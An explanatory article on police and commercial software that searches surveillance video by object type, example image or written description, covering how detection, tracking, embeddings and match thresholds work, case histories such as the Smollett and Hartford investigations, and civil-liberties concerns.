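# Searching Surveillance Video by Example or by Type of Person or Object: Uses in Investigation and Civil-Liberties Concerns

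## What it means to search a video archive

Surveillance video search uses software to find people, vehicles or objects in recorded footage. The user supplies a category ("white van"), a written description ("man with a red backpack") or a picture, and the software returns the clips or still images that fit best, each with its camera and time. Police use it to look for suspects, vehicles and missing people. Shops, campuses and transport operators use many of the same products. Two older technologies, face recognition and license-plate reading, often run on the same camera networks, and people tend to treat all three as one in public debate.

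*Surveillance Video Querying With A Human-in-the-Loop* (Stonebraker, Bhargava and colleagues, 2020) describes an assault case from West Lafayette, Indiana. The police had a time, a place and a description of a suspect of medium height in jeans and a baseball cap. The department spent hours looking through recordings by eye for someone who matched. Video from a public bus showed a man who fit the description, which led to his arrest.

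The researchers then built a prototype, SurvQ, for cases of this kind. They did not re-run the bus case through it, so the second version of the investigation describes how they intended it to work. Before anyone searches, the software builds an index by taking one frame per second from each camera, marking the people in it and storing what it can detect about each one. A detective fills in a form with the time, the location and the suspect's characteristics, and the system turns the form into a database query. Matching clips appear in a list, on a map or along a timeline. The detective plays them, marks the useful ones and goes through them again. The detective still judges who is in the picture, but has far less footage to watch.

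West Lafayette's police gave the researchers a list of the 31 properties they most wanted to search for. Stonebraker and colleagues found the list surprisingly modest and thought its shortness might help with citizens' privacy concerns. However, it included race ("White", "Black", "Hispanic" and "Asian") as well as properties such as jeans, beards, tattoos, backpacks and skateboards.

### Kinds of search

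An entity-type search returns every instance of a class, such as people, trucks or bags, and usually lets the user narrow the results by attributes such as colour. BriefCam, a product common in American police departments, sorts people into men, women and children, distinguishes types of vehicle and recognizes animals, according to a user manual obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. It can also filter a crowd by the colour and length of clothing or by hair colour, including pink.

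In query by example, the user selects a person or object in one image, and the software finds the recorded images most like it. The software represents each image as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and ranks the recorded images by how close their embeddings are to that of the selected image. Researchers call this task re-identification when the images come from different cameras or different times. Despite the name, a match means only that two images probably show the same person, and does not show who that person is.

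Description search lets the user type anything in ordinary words. *Flock FreeForm*, a product page from Flock Safety, the largest American plate-reader company, gives "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" and "dark SUV with rear bumper damage" as sample queries. Entity-type search limits the user to a menu of classes and attributes that the designers chose in advance, whereas a description can include traits that no designer would have put on the menu.

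Investigators can combine these methods by searching for a description, then using a picture of a candidate it finds as the example for the next search. These searches are normally retrospective, meaning they run over recorded footage, but a live alert applies the same query to footage as it arrives. SurvQ used one form for both, since each query also stayed in the database and was applied to new footage. Flock offers alerts alongside its searches. An agency that buys a tool for searching recorded footage may therefore need little more than a change of settings to watch for someone live.

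Face recognition, by contrast, measures a face and compares the result with a database of stored faces, usually of known people, so it can identify someone by name. Appearance search uses the whole figure, including clothes, build, hair and carried items. *Assisted video surveillance of persons-of-interest*, a patent filed in 2012, gives two practical reasons for this approach. Face recognition begins to degrade at resolutions as high as 90 pixels between the eyes, far more than surveillance video typically provides, and an investigator with only an eyewitness description has no enrolled face to compare. Commercial products nevertheless offer both. A BriefCam user can select a face, add it to a watchlist and retrieve every clip that contains it.

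A license-plate reader turns the characters on a plate into text, which police can link to a registered owner. A plate belongs to one vehicle, whereas thousands of people may own the same jacket, so we can infer little about the accuracy of a jacket search from the accuracy of plate reading. Evidence about conduct, such as how officers behave when they can search an archive of other people's movements, is relevant to both. The boundary between reading an identifier and searching by type is also less clear for vehicles than for people. Some plate readers record a car's make, colour and damage, and searching their images for a "dark SUV" is an entity-type search that doesn't use the plate.

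### Who holds the footage

Cities own many of the cameras. Hartford, Connecticut, has installed close to 1,300 since 2015, according to StateTech's *How Real-Time Crime Centers Draw on Video Surveillance* (2026). Police officers wear others. In *Surveillance, Profits, and the Police*, a paper from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Stanley and Yu (2026) cite a figure that 82% of US law enforcement agencies have body cameras. Each camera may produce hours of video a day. Dashboard cameras and drones also record video, and plate readers are starting to collect it along with plate numbers, times and locations.

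Private camera owners take part to different degrees. Under a camera registry, as Atlas of Surveillance's *Glossary* defines it, residents and businesses only tell the police which cameras they have, so detectives know whom to ask after a crime. Other owners link their cameras directly to the police. Lieutenant Shane Smith of the DeKalb County police in Georgia told StateTech that after a shooting at a gas station, staff at headquarters can use such a link to pull up the recording, find the suspect and send a still image to officers on the street. Without the link, he said, officers may wait hours for someone who can open the recording system.

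These links determine how far a search reaches, because the software can run on any network of digital cameras. Chicago's police have access to more than 32,000 linked cameras, and Atlas of Surveillance's *Atlanta Police Department* puts that city's total at about 11,000. A search can also extend beyond the city. Where sharing is on, FreeForm's users can search the cameras of other agencies, campuses and businesses. Vendors also increasingly store the recordings on their own servers. Stanley and Yu report that Flock, which already pools license plate data nationally, is moving to centralize video too.

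### Real-time crime centers and the three police uses

Police usually bring these feeds together in a real-time crime center, a facility that combines cameras with emergency calls, gunshot detectors, plate readers and police records. The idea dates from New York City in 2005, according to CJTTEC's *Real-Time Crime Centers*, a 2025 brief from a technology-testing center that works with the US Department of Justice. Much of the work is routine. The center in Ogden, Utah, handled about 5,000 requests in 2023, most of them from officers and neighbouring agencies seeking information.

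Not every real-time crime center has software that searches by appearance, and many of the best-known successes did not depend on it. PERF's *Real-time crime centers are transforming policing* (2026), a letter from the Police Executive Research Forum to its members, describes the search for a man who had stabbed two women in Arizona and fled in a stolen vehicle. Plate readers in Scottsdale detected the vehicle, staff turned traffic cameras to find it, and a shopping mall's cameras and a drone guided officers to the driver, who was also wanted for a murder in Manhattan. The case is good evidence for plate readers and linked cameras, but it does not show whether a search for clothing would have found the man.

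Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, distinguishes three police uses of video analytics in *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* (2025). In live monitoring, officers watch the feeds as a kind of virtual patrol. They can do this without analytics, but if the software is on, it identifies, sorts and stores everything that passes through the picture while they watch, so even uneventful footage becomes searchable.

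Retrospective search is the use that matters most to investigators, and Ferguson distinguishes two kinds. In the first, an officer responding to a report of a robbery at a certain corner at 2:00 PM rolls back the recording from that corner, much as detectives once rewound a videotape. The second is a query across linked cameras, which does not require a known location. An officer can use it to find every blue car the cameras recorded, or to follow one person backwards from camera to camera. Chicago police used BriefCam to do the latter in 2019, after the actor Jussie Smollett reported an attack that no camera had captured. By their account, they followed two men's movements back through public and private cameras to where the men had come from. They identified the men and came to believe that Smollett had staged the attack.

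Staff who use these tools mostly talk about saving time. Brad Cushman, who oversees the video feeds at the crime center in Spokane County, Washington, told StateTech that his colleagues used to watch footage at its original speed and can now compress hours into minutes with BriefCam. On Flock Safety's page, an operator in Elk Grove, California, compares looking through 6,000 results for the right car with getting three from FreeForm. This is a customer's impression on a sales page, and it concerns vehicles, but it does show that the saving comes from reducing the number of images somebody has to look at.

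The remaining use is alerting on unusual activity, such as movement in an alley that is normally empty at night or a bag that nobody collects. EFF found in the manual for Avigilon, a camera maker owned by Motorola Solutions, that one algorithm takes two weeks to learn the normal motion in a scene and another takes a week to learn the normal activity of people and cars. City streets are hard to predict, and Ferguson reports that few police systems use such alerts widely. The alerts work best in places like parks and closed parking lots, where any movement is unusual.

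### Origins

Searching by example began with still pictures. In the 1990s IBM's QBIC ("query by image content") system let users search a collection for images that resembled a sample in colour, texture or shape. The idea spread to video through military interest. In the late 2000s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded a programme called VIRAT to help analysts search large archives of aerial footage, including by submitting a clip of the activity they wanted to find.

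Around the same time, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory were working on attribute search for crowded places such as airports. The 2012 patent describes two search modes that today's products still offer. In one, the user enters a profile (clothing colour, gender, height, bags) and limits the search by time and place. In the other, the user picks an image of a person, and the software trains a detector for that person and looks for other appearances. In both modes, the system can then reconstruct the person's path.

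Commercial products followed. BriefCam, an Israeli company, first became known for condensing video by showing objects from different times in a single short clip, and later added filters for class, clothing and colour. Avigilon's Appearance Search let users query by example by clicking on a person. According to Queen Mary University of London, Veritone bought the technology for its tracker in 2022 from Vision Semantics, a company that the computer-vision professor Sean Gong founded in 2007 on the basis of re-identification research. The university presents it as a way to follow people without face recognition, useful when the light is poor or the person is looking away.

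When Flock Safety (2025) announced FreeForm in February 2025, it offered plain-language searches for vehicles, such as a "blue SUV with a racing stripe", and it promised vehicle leads in *Introducing FreeForm*, its invitation to the early-access programme. The current version also searches video for people. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *Flock’s new AI tool lets police search people by movement* on a WIRED investigation of a Flock tool that lets police search for people by how they drive, without starting from a plate, a name or a crime.

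### How widely police use these searches

There seems to be no public count for 2026 of the agencies that search video by appearance. During the Covid-19 pandemic, EFF found more than 35 agencies with advanced video analytics. Newer figures cover related subjects. For crime centers, CJTTEC gives estimates of over 300 agencies from the centers' own association and over 150 from EFF, which defines the term differently from the association. NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026) reports rapid growth in Fusus, software from the police supplier Axon that combines feeds for crime centers. Just over 100 agencies had it in 2024, and Axon says more than twice as many have it now. EFF, citing the news site 404 Media, notes that the system already included over 200,000 cameras in 2024.

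Plate data has spread much further. Thousands of agencies in 49 states can search Flock's records, according to Fortune's *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (2026). Searches for people by appearance appear to be far rarer, or at least less visible. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* (July 2026) documents at least hundreds of them in that one product, including "person on skateboard" and "heavy-set male with a black and white hat". Some covered many hundreds of cameras at once, and some mentioned the target's race or signs of political affiliation. Together, the figures suggest that the cameras and software for such searches are already in place across much of the country.

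Police departments and their suppliers want to use these searches because they believe the crimes solved and people found outweigh the risk of misuse. Some civil-liberties advocates want a ban because anyone who has passed a camera can later be searched for, suspect or not. Others would allow the searches under strict rules, such as short retention periods, regular audits and limits on surveillance near sensitive places like abortion clinics.

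## How the software finds a person or an object

The software does most of its processing before anyone searches. As video arrives, it finds the people and vehicles, reduces each one to a short description, and stores the description with the time and the camera. A search compares the query with these descriptions, and the software returns to the video only when the user wants to watch a clip.

*Hash-based Appearance Search* (Alcock, Azizabadifarahani and colleagues, 2020), a patent application from the camera maker Avigilon, describes nearly all the steps the software takes to find a person or an object. The product on sale may differ from the design in the application, but research systems follow much the same steps.

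### From frames to tracks

The software first runs a detector, which draws a box around each object it recognizes in a frame and assigns it a class, such as "person" or "vehicle", and a confidence score. Avigilon's design starts by separating the moving parts of the picture from the still background. It then treats each connected moving patch above a certain size as an object and classifies it. SurvQ, the West Lafayette prototype, uses a neural network called YOLO, which Stonebraker and colleagues chose because it was fast enough that it might keep up with many cameras. If the detector misses someone, that person gets no entry in the index, so later searches of the index won't find them.

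Detection alone produces far too many records. West Lafayette's footage showed about five people per frame, so the researchers expected 60,000 records a minute from 200 cameras at one frame per second. That would be 86 million a day if the rate held around the clock, and most would repeat a person recorded a second earlier.

Tracking removes this repetition. The software works out which boxes in successive frames show the same object, usually from their position, movement and appearance, and gives them the same track number. If people stayed in view for 43 seconds on average, tracking would reduce the 86 million records to about two million tracks.

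The software then selects a good picture from each track. Avigilon's design keeps a list of the crops (the parts of the frame inside the box) with the highest confidence, for example the top ten. When the person leaves the scene, the software picks the crop from this list in which the person takes up the most pixels. It can also learn how tall people usually look at each point in the camera's view and discard crops that don't fit, since these probably don't show people.

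Crowds make tracking harder because people keep disappearing behind one another. *Assisted video surveillance of persons-of-interest*, the 2012 patent, gives this as a reason to save a separate record of each person in each frame and match the records later. When a tracker loses someone and then finds them again, the index holds two tracks of the same person, and a search may find only one.

### Attribute labels

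An attribute label describes a property that the designers chose in advance, such as the colour of a person's shirt. Some labelling methods are very simple. SurvQ divides each figure into sections, matches every pixel to the nearest of a set of standard colours, and labels each section with its most common colour. If the lower half is labelled blue, the software guesses that the person is wearing jeans. Stonebraker and colleagues could detect about half of the police department's 31 properties by combining such rules with the object's shape and some common-sense reasoning. The rules need no training data, but their results depend on the light, which changes with the weather and the time of day.

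Other attributes need a classifier trained on labelled examples. The researchers found that a suitable classifier took roughly 1,000 images, which had to resemble the footage. A jeans classifier trained on high-quality pictures from the web failed to recognize jeans in surveillance video, where people are small, badly lit and often facing away. Tattoos were even harder to recognize because they occupy only a few pixels. A search menu can therefore include an attribute that the software seldom detects.

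With labels, searching for a man in a red T-shirt and jeans on a certain street between two and three o'clock is an ordinary database lookup. Avigilon's design offers menus for gender, age range, clothing type and colour, hair colour, footwear colour and accessories.

### Embeddings

The software also passes the chosen crop through a neural network that turns it into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Avigilon's design uses 48 numbers for each image, and larger models use several hundred. No single number stands for a hat or a beard, but similar images get similar lists, so the software can compare two people without naming any of their features.

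This property comes from training. Alcock and colleagues describe a Siamese network, in which the same network processes both images of a pair. Developers train it on millions of pairs, some similar and some dissimilar. A formula called a contrastive loss gives a high penalty when similar images get distant embeddings or dissimilar images get close ones, and training adjusts the network to reduce the penalty. If the similar pairs show the same person from the front and from behind, the network can learn to give those two views close embeddings.

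Each entry in the index contains the embedding, any labels, the camera, the time, and the position of the box in the frame. The software can use the last three to find the right moment in the recording.

### From fixed labels to free descriptions

*LOVO* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for finding objects in large video collections, compares several kinds of search on traffic footage from an intersection in Bellevue, Washington. Systems with an index of fixed classes answered the query "car" in about half a second, but could not handle "SUV", which was not one of their classes, or a sentence about one car's position relative to another. *LAVA* (Yu, 2025), which presents a language-driven system for traffic video, criticizes database-style queries for the same reason.

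A vision-language model lets users search by description without being limited to a fixed list of terms. Its developers train an image encoder and a text encoder together on pictures with matching descriptions. Training moves each picture's embedding towards that of its own description and away from those of other descriptions. Afterwards, the phrase "man in blue shirt" has an embedding close to those of pictures of men in blue shirts. The index needs to hold only image embeddings, so the software can build it before anyone enters a query. The same index can be searched by example or by description.

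In text-based person retrieval, software searches for images of a person who matches a typed description. According to *Speech-based Person Retrieval* (2026), early methods matched the whole image with the whole text, later ones also matched smaller parts of each, and a growing number now start from large pretrained vision-language models. The paper's own method uses a spoken description instead of a typed one, which may be easier for a witness to give.

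Representing a whole sentence as a single embedding loses some of its meaning, especially how things relate to each other. When a query describes a person in a black suit walking on a road, LOVO's first search looks for the suit and the road but not the walking. A slower model then examines the query together with each of the best candidates and reorders them. Removing this second stage reduced average precision (a measure of ranking quality on which 1 is perfect) from 0.29 to 0.09 for a query about a red car side by side with another car. Both scores are low, but LOVO did much better on a simple query for a person walking on the street.

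Flock Safety says FreeForm's results for people come from video feeds, while its results for vehicles can also come from plate readers.

### Comparing and ranking

The usual measure of how close a query's embedding is to a stored one is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers when we treat them as arrows in space:

cos(q, v) = (q · v) / (‖q‖ ‖v‖)

Here q is the query and v is a stored embedding. To get q · v, we multiply each number in q by the number in the same position in v and add up the results. The length ‖q‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of q's numbers. Many systems scale every embedding to length 1 beforehand, so the bottom of the fraction is 1 and only q · v has to be computed.

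Suppose a picture of a suspect has the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the index holds three tracks. Real embeddings are much longer, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Track | Embedding | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 | 0.96 |
| B | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 | 0.48 |
| C | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0 + 0 × 0.8 | 0.36 |

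The software shows A first, then B, then C. Avigilon's main design uses the straight-line distance between embeddings instead of the cosine. Liu and colleagues note that for embeddings of length 1, this distance equals √(2 − 2 cos(q, v)). The distance therefore shrinks as the cosine grows, so both methods produce the same order for these embeddings.

A score of 0.96 means only that this network gave the two images similar embeddings, not that there is a 96% chance they show the same person. In an example from Alcock and colleagues, a close match scores 0.997 and a clearly worse one still scores 0.741. We can't tell whether a score is high until we know what scores unrelated images usually get.

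Comparing the query with every stored embedding becomes slow when the index covers a long period. Many systems therefore use an approximate search, which groups similar embeddings and checks only the groups nearest to the query. Alcock and colleagues note that this is faster but can miss true matches. In tests of LOVO, comparing the query with every embedding made the first stage of the search 57% to 289% slower, though it still took well under a second. The second stage took about a second per frame it re-examined, and a complete search of an hour of the Bellevue footage took 27 seconds.

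### When the person is not in the footage

Now suppose the suspect, who was track A, had never passed the cameras. The index would contain only B and C, and the software would rank B first with a score of 0.48. The results page would still show a best match, although neither track is the suspect.

*Evolution of ReID* (Bhuiyan, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a survey of re-identification, defines the task as finding the stored image with the smallest distance from the query. Some image always meets that definition, even if none shows the person sought. *HotSpotter to HardSpotter* (2026) describes the same problem in software that recognizes individual animals from photographs, which returns a best match even if the animal has never been photographed before. A search for a complete license plate, by contrast, compares characters, so the software can report that no plate matches.

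The common remedy is a threshold, a minimum score a result must reach before the software shows it. In our example, the software shows only track A at a threshold of 0.7, or nothing if A is absent. At 0.4 it also shows B. At 0.97 it hides even A, so the investigator would miss the suspect.

Raising the threshold usually improves precision, the share of returned results that are correct, but lowers recall, the share of correct items that the search returns. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) describes the same trade-off in face recognition and notes that a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest. Its error rates can't be applied to searches for clothing, but the trade-off exists in any system that accepts results above a certain score.

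No single threshold suits every system. Alcock and colleagues mention 70% for one type of search and 80% for another, but only as examples. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) reports that the best threshold for face matching varies with the software, the operating conditions and the demographics of the people in the images, so it has to be determined for each deployment. The same is probably true of appearance search. On a winter evening when most people wear dark coats, many strangers will look alike to the software, and a threshold that worked in July may return too many of them as matches.

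The right threshold can also differ from person to person. *Identity-Conditioned Score Fusion for Open-Set Person Re-Identification* (Yao, Nazarovs and colleagues, 2026) explains that some people tend to get high scores when the software compares them with strangers, so a single threshold produces more false matches for them than for others. The paper's method judges each new score against a known person relative to the highest scores that other people get against that person. This requires a collection of images already labelled by person, which an ordinary index of passers-by does not provide.

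*HotSpotter to HardSpotter* avoids that requirement by setting a threshold for each query. It uses the query's scores against the whole collection to estimate how high other animals would score by chance. It accepts the best match only if the probability of a different animal scoring that high is at most one divided by the size of the collection. The threshold depends on size because a larger archive contains more lookalikes. If one track in 100,000 closely resembled a suspect by chance, a day with two million tracks would contain about 20 such tracks.

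Yao and colleagues add that software can rank candidates well when the right person is always in the collection, yet be unreliable at rejecting people who are not in it. An investigator rarely knows beforehand whether the person is there. A low threshold may be reasonable when a detective will review the candidates anyway, as long as the detective remembers that the list may contain no correct match. A false match is more serious when a live alert sends officers to the scene.

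### Indexing in advance or on demand

The software can process all video as it arrives, or process only the relevant part when someone runs a search. Indexing all the video as it arrives makes later searches fast, but it also creates an entry for everyone the detector picks up before there is any crime to investigate.

Labeling all video as it arrived used to be expensive. In West Lafayette, one server needed about 15 seconds to find and analyze the people in a minute of video, so it could keep up with about four cameras, and 200 cameras would have needed 50 servers. Stonebraker and colleagues concluded that the city could not afford this. SurvQ therefore gave priority to video recorded near the time and place of known incidents and put off the rest until a query needed it. They wrote that, in the worst case, the software would classify only video relevant to an incident. They chose this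 design to save money, but it also keeps many uninvolved people out of the index.

Indexing all footage in advance has since become more practical. Liu and colleagues' LOVO processed an hour of the Bellevue footage in 192 seconds on a single graphics card, partly because it analyzes only selected key frames. It does this once, and every later search uses the result. FiGO, an older system that runs its detectors on the video again for each query, took up to 85 times as long to search. Yu's LAVA is a compromise that uses sampling to find promising segments before it looks for objects in them.

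On-demand processing still has the advantage of being able to use the newest model. Embeddings from different networks are not comparable, even when they contain the same number of values. An agency that switches to a better model must therefore reprocess its old footage to search old and new together. Once it has deleted the footage, it can search those days only with the old model.

Keeping an index costs very little. For two million tracks a day, with 512 numbers for each track and 4 bytes for each number, the embeddings take up

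2,000,000 × 512 × 4 bytes = 4,096,000,000 bytes,

or about 4.1 gigabytes. A year of them comes to about 1.5 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. By comparison, Liu and colleagues put the video from a single camera at up to 20 gigabytes a day. At that rate, 200 cameras would produce 4,000 gigabytes a day, roughly a thousand times as much as the embeddings. With Avigilon's 48 numbers per image, the daily total would fall below 0.4 gigabytes.

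Systems that store more than one embedding per object need more storage space. LOVO stores an embedding for each small patch of a frame, and in one experiment its index took 7,976 megabytes. Indexing only key frames cut this to 2,453 megabytes.

Because the index is so small, an agency can keep it long after deleting the video, unless its retention rules cover both. Avigilon's design saves space by storing the embedding without the crop, which the software can cut from the recording again later. If the recording is gone, a search can still show when and where someone similar passed a camera, but nobody can check the match by eye. An agency could avoid this by saving the crops too. Two million crops at 20 kilobytes each would add 40 gigabytes a day, or 1% of the video in this example.

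### Linking cameras into a route

So far, each track belongs to one camera. Re-identification connects tracks from different cameras, whose views usually do not overlap, by comparing embeddings in the same way. This is harder than matching within one camera's video. Bhuiyan and colleagues explain that posture, viewpoint and lighting can make one person look different on two cameras, while two people in similar clothes can look the same.

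The survey traces the idea to 1997, when Huang and Russell modelled how an object's appearance changes between cameras. For years, researchers designed the features by hand, often as counts of the colours in each part of the body. From 2014 they turned to neural networks that learn from pairs of images. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) notes that networks generally do worse without labelled pairs showing how a person's appearance varies between cameras. A city with new cameras often has no such pairs, because nobody has marked who appears where in its footage.

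Some systems build routes automatically. In *Online 3D Multi-Camera Perception through Robust 2D Tracking and Depth-based Late Aggregation* (2025), each camera first produces its own tracks. The software then compares people's embeddings across cameras, groups those that are similar enough, and gives each group a shared number. It also calculates where everyone is on a common map and does not join people who are too far apart. It never joins two people who appear on one camera at the same moment, because they cannot be the same person. When cameras are streets apart, software can also use travel time to rule out matches that would require someone to move impossibly fast.

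A user generally wants one route rather than everyone's. *Refer-CityFlow and M3Track* (2026) starts with a description tied to one camera and time period. The software builds routes across all the cameras but keeps only those that include a track from that camera in that period. This restriction doesn't apply to the other cameras, so the route can extend to places the user never mentioned.

In other systems, a person confirms each step. The system in *Assisted video surveillance of persons-of-interest* reconstructs a path from the times and locations of the images that the user has marked as correct, and it can join the clips into a single video. Human checking matters because one wrong match adds part of a stranger's journey to the suspect's route.

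These comparisons rely heavily on clothing, so the software can lose track of a person's route when they change a jacket. Yao and colleagues address this by combining separate models for face, body and gait. The design from Alcock and colleagues can also use face embeddings, alone or with embeddings of the whole figure. A product that searches by "appearance" may therefore use facial features too, and we can't tell from that word whether it does.

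### Using the results to search again

The first search often uses a poor picture, such as one of the person's back. In Avigilon's design, the user selects the results that seem to show the right person, and the software uses their embeddings as new queries. A side view may then lead to other side views that the first query missed. The user can repeat this until they have enough images, and can remove any that later look wrong.

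A second version of the search runs backwards or forwards in time from an image. The user can search backwards from an image of a bag to find out who left it, or forwards from the last known image of a lost child to find the child. Each time the user picks a result, its time becomes the starting point for the next search. If the user picks the wrong child, the next search follows that child from that moment on, and the results may seem convincing because they do show one person moving through the building.

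Feedback can also change how the software scores results. In the 2012 patent, the detector for a particular person learns from confirmed images of that person as positive examples and images of other people as negative ones, which helps it focus on what distinguishes the person from others in the area. TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*, an account of WIRED's reconstruction of Flock's interface, reports that officers can rate results for relevance and accuracy and that the software uses the ratings to refine the results page.

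When the only source is a witness, the feedback can be verbal. Witnesses tend to mention what is easy to put into words and leave out details that would distinguish one person in a dark jacket from another. *LLaVA-ReID* (2025) therefore asks the witness questions over several rounds. After each answer, the software updates its ranking and uses the current candidates to choose the next question.

In *Interactive Person Retrieval with On-the-Fly Visual Feedback* (Qian, Zhang and Wang, 2026), the software also shows the witness one of the candidates. The witness might say that the real suspect had a lighter bag. The software adds this remark to the description, asks about something still unknown, adds the answer, and ranks the whole collection again. In the researchers' tests, this gave better results than earlier interactive methods.

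However, this research used a simulated witness, based on a detailed written description, whose memory did not change. A real witness may forget details or guess, and after seeing several candidates may start to remember one of their faces instead of the suspect's.

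## The case investigators make

Police and vendors usually begin by pointing out that cities and campuses have far more cameras than anyone can watch. In StateScoop's *New vehicle and people tracking software doesn’t need biometrics or license plates*, Jon Gacek, general manager of Veritone's public-sector business, recalled a university police chief who had access to 3,000 cameras but no practical way to monitor them. If those cameras run around the clock, they record 72,000 hours of video a day. Watching all of it would take 9,000 people, each looking at one feed for an eight-hour shift.

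Chris Mastroianni, the police sergeant who supervises Hartford's crime center, and the researcher Lisa Barao reviewed 243 investigations of gun homicides and nonfatal shootings in the city. Analysts had found relevant video in about 51% of them, according to ASIS International's *Technology and Talent Boost Crime Solvability in Hartford* (2025). Witnesses and victims of shootings are often afraid to talk, so a recording may be the best lead available, though Mastroianni doesn't expect much from cameras alone.

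Supporters add that officers already have the right to watch the footage. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court held that people driving on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements from place to place. As Ferguson explains in *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision*, the Court also found that nothing in the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, stops police from enhancing their senses with technology. Supporters argue that if a detective may watch the recording from a street-corner camera, the detective may also use software to find the right minute sooner. *Knotts* concerned a radio beeper that helped police follow one car, and lawyers disagree about whether its reasoning extends to searching a whole city's cameras.

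### Tracing two men through Chicago

The Smollett investigation is the best-known example of a search that did not depend on a face or a license plate. Smollett told police that two masked men had attacked him at about 2 a.m. on January 29, 2019. Detectives had no video of the reported attack, so they started from footage of two men walking nearby.

Detectives first tracked the men's movements after the reported attack. Associated Press' *Chicago's vast camera network helped Smollett investigation* reports that they used 35 police cameras and more than 20 private ones. The men walked away and got into a cab. Detectives interviewed the driver, obtained video from inside the cab and followed its route to the North Side, where residents' doorbell cameras showed the men on foot again. Detectives then traced the men's movements before the reported attack and found that they had arrived in the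 area in a ride-share car.

That discovery helped investigators identify the men as the brothers Ola and Abel Osundairo, according to BuzzFeed News' *This Is How Chicago Detectives Cracked The Jussie Smollett Case*. The video had led detectives to a trip, and a company might have a record of the customer's name. They also interviewed more than 100 people and executed over 50 search warrants and subpoenas. The brothers told police that Smollett had paid them to stage the attack. A jury convicted Smollett in 2021, but the Illinois Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2024 because prosecutors had broken an earlier agreement to drop the charges.

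It is harder to say how much of this was due to the software. Jonathan Lewin, the Chicago police technology chief, said in Government Technology's *How Tech Helped Chicago Police Solve the Jussie Smollett Case* that detectives used tools such as BriefCam to search video from hundreds of cameras. According to the Associated Press and BuzzFeed News, the commander of the detectives credited the cameras, the residents who shared recordings and ordinary detective work. Both accounts may be right, if the software helped narrow hundreds of cameras to the 55 or so that mattered. But neither man said how many hours it saved, and with enough time detectives could have followed the same trail by hand.

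### A white van in Hartford

A Hartford case shows how a search can speed up an investigation. According to police, a man in a white van stopped beside a ten-year-old girl walking to her school bus, told her to get in, and exposed himself when she refused. Analysts selected cameras in the area, set a time window and used BriefCam to narrow the results by vehicle. Sergeant Johnmichael O'Hare said in NBC Connecticut's *Hartford Police Arrest Man Accused of Trying to Get 10 Year Old* that they viewed two hours of video in about three minutes. They found a white 2003 Econoline leaving the scene and got its plate number, which led them to a suspect.

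They then ran the same search on video from 6 to 8 a.m. on each of the previous ten school days. On September 5, the van had circled the block three times between 7:06 and 7:20, O'Hare said in FOX61's *Video surveillance technology credited for catching alleged child predator*. At the rate O'Hare gave, the 20 hours of video would take about half an hour to view. Few departments would have watched 20 hours of footage from days when nobody had reported a crime. The suspect denied exposing himself, and both news reports were published before any verdict.

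Goldmeier (2019), in *Leveraging Street Surveillance and Enhancing Video Investigation*, a post on BriefCam's blog, writes that the footage showed the driver approaching children on other mornings. In the local reports, the police had described only a van circling a block on one earlier morning. The post also credits BriefCam with locating a drug house in Hartford by mapping foot traffic, which spared detectives days of watching from cars and rooftops.

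Another vendor account, a BriefCam brochure (2018), describes the investigation of a fatal shooting at a Hartford nightclub. The only leads were witnesses' descriptions of the suspect and the vehicle. Police searched video from several days before the shooting for similar vehicles and found one that had stopped at a red light hours before the crime, with the driver's face visible. They obtained a warrant to take the suspect's DNA, which matched evidence from the scene. If the brochure is accurate, the search produced a lead that police could check against independent evidence.

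### A missing child

Vendors often cite searches for missing children, where the value of speed is easy to see. BriefCam describes a child who went missing on a cruise ship while the company was training the ship's security staff. The parents had no current photograph with them, so staff entered the child's gender and clothing color, and the software searched video from 300 cameras for matching children. Staff sorted the results from newest to oldest, removed the irrelevant ones, and found the child on a lower deck less than ten minutes after the child was reported missing.

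The vendor's account gives no name, date or ship, so nobody outside the company can easily check it. It also describes favorable conditions. The child could not leave the ship, relatively few children would have matched the description, and an expert from BriefCam was there to help. In a city, the same filters might return hundreds of children. But a rough search is still useful in a case like this, because staff can go to the place and look, and a wrong result wastes only a few minutes.

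Claims of larger numbers of missing people found mostly involve license plates. In an interview quoted in *Flock CEO* (Greenhalgh, 2026), Flock's chief executive said the company had helped find almost a thousand missing people in July 2026. This is the vendor's own figure for all its products, and it doesn't show how many of those people would have been found anyway.

### Recent cases

Recent searches for people are harder to document. In MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition bans* (2025), Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, said that several ongoing cases included video evidence from the company's tracker, Track, but that he could not name them. Recent cases that supporters describe publicly tend to involve vehicles.

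Ned Donovan, a police officer in the southeastern United States, describes a hit-and-run case in *A cop's case for Flock*, an August 2026 essay in the magazine Works in Progress. He had only the car's model and color and a rough time. A search of Flock's images found a matching car that entered his jurisdiction undamaged and left with a large dent. This was an entity-type search on plate-reader images, and the dent gave him a reason to suspect that car over others of the same model. The account is his own, and he doesn't mention an arrest.

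*The Flock Camera Debate*, a commentary newsletter by uspresscorps that favors the cameras, credits Flock with locating the suspect in the Brown University mass shooting after police traced his Nissan back through 14 camera hits in Providence. Like the hit-and-run, this case is evidence for retrospective search of vehicles, but it provides little evidence about finding a person by clothing.

### Searching without faces

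Veritone presents Track's lack of face recognition as an advantage for both investigators and privacy. Steelberg told MIT Technology Review that Track began as an attempt to help police find suspects when the law forbids tracking their faces. Because the software relies on the rest of a person's appearance, it also works when someone is masked. Gacek told StateScoop that police also want to follow vehicles without relying on license plates, because criminals often remove or change them.

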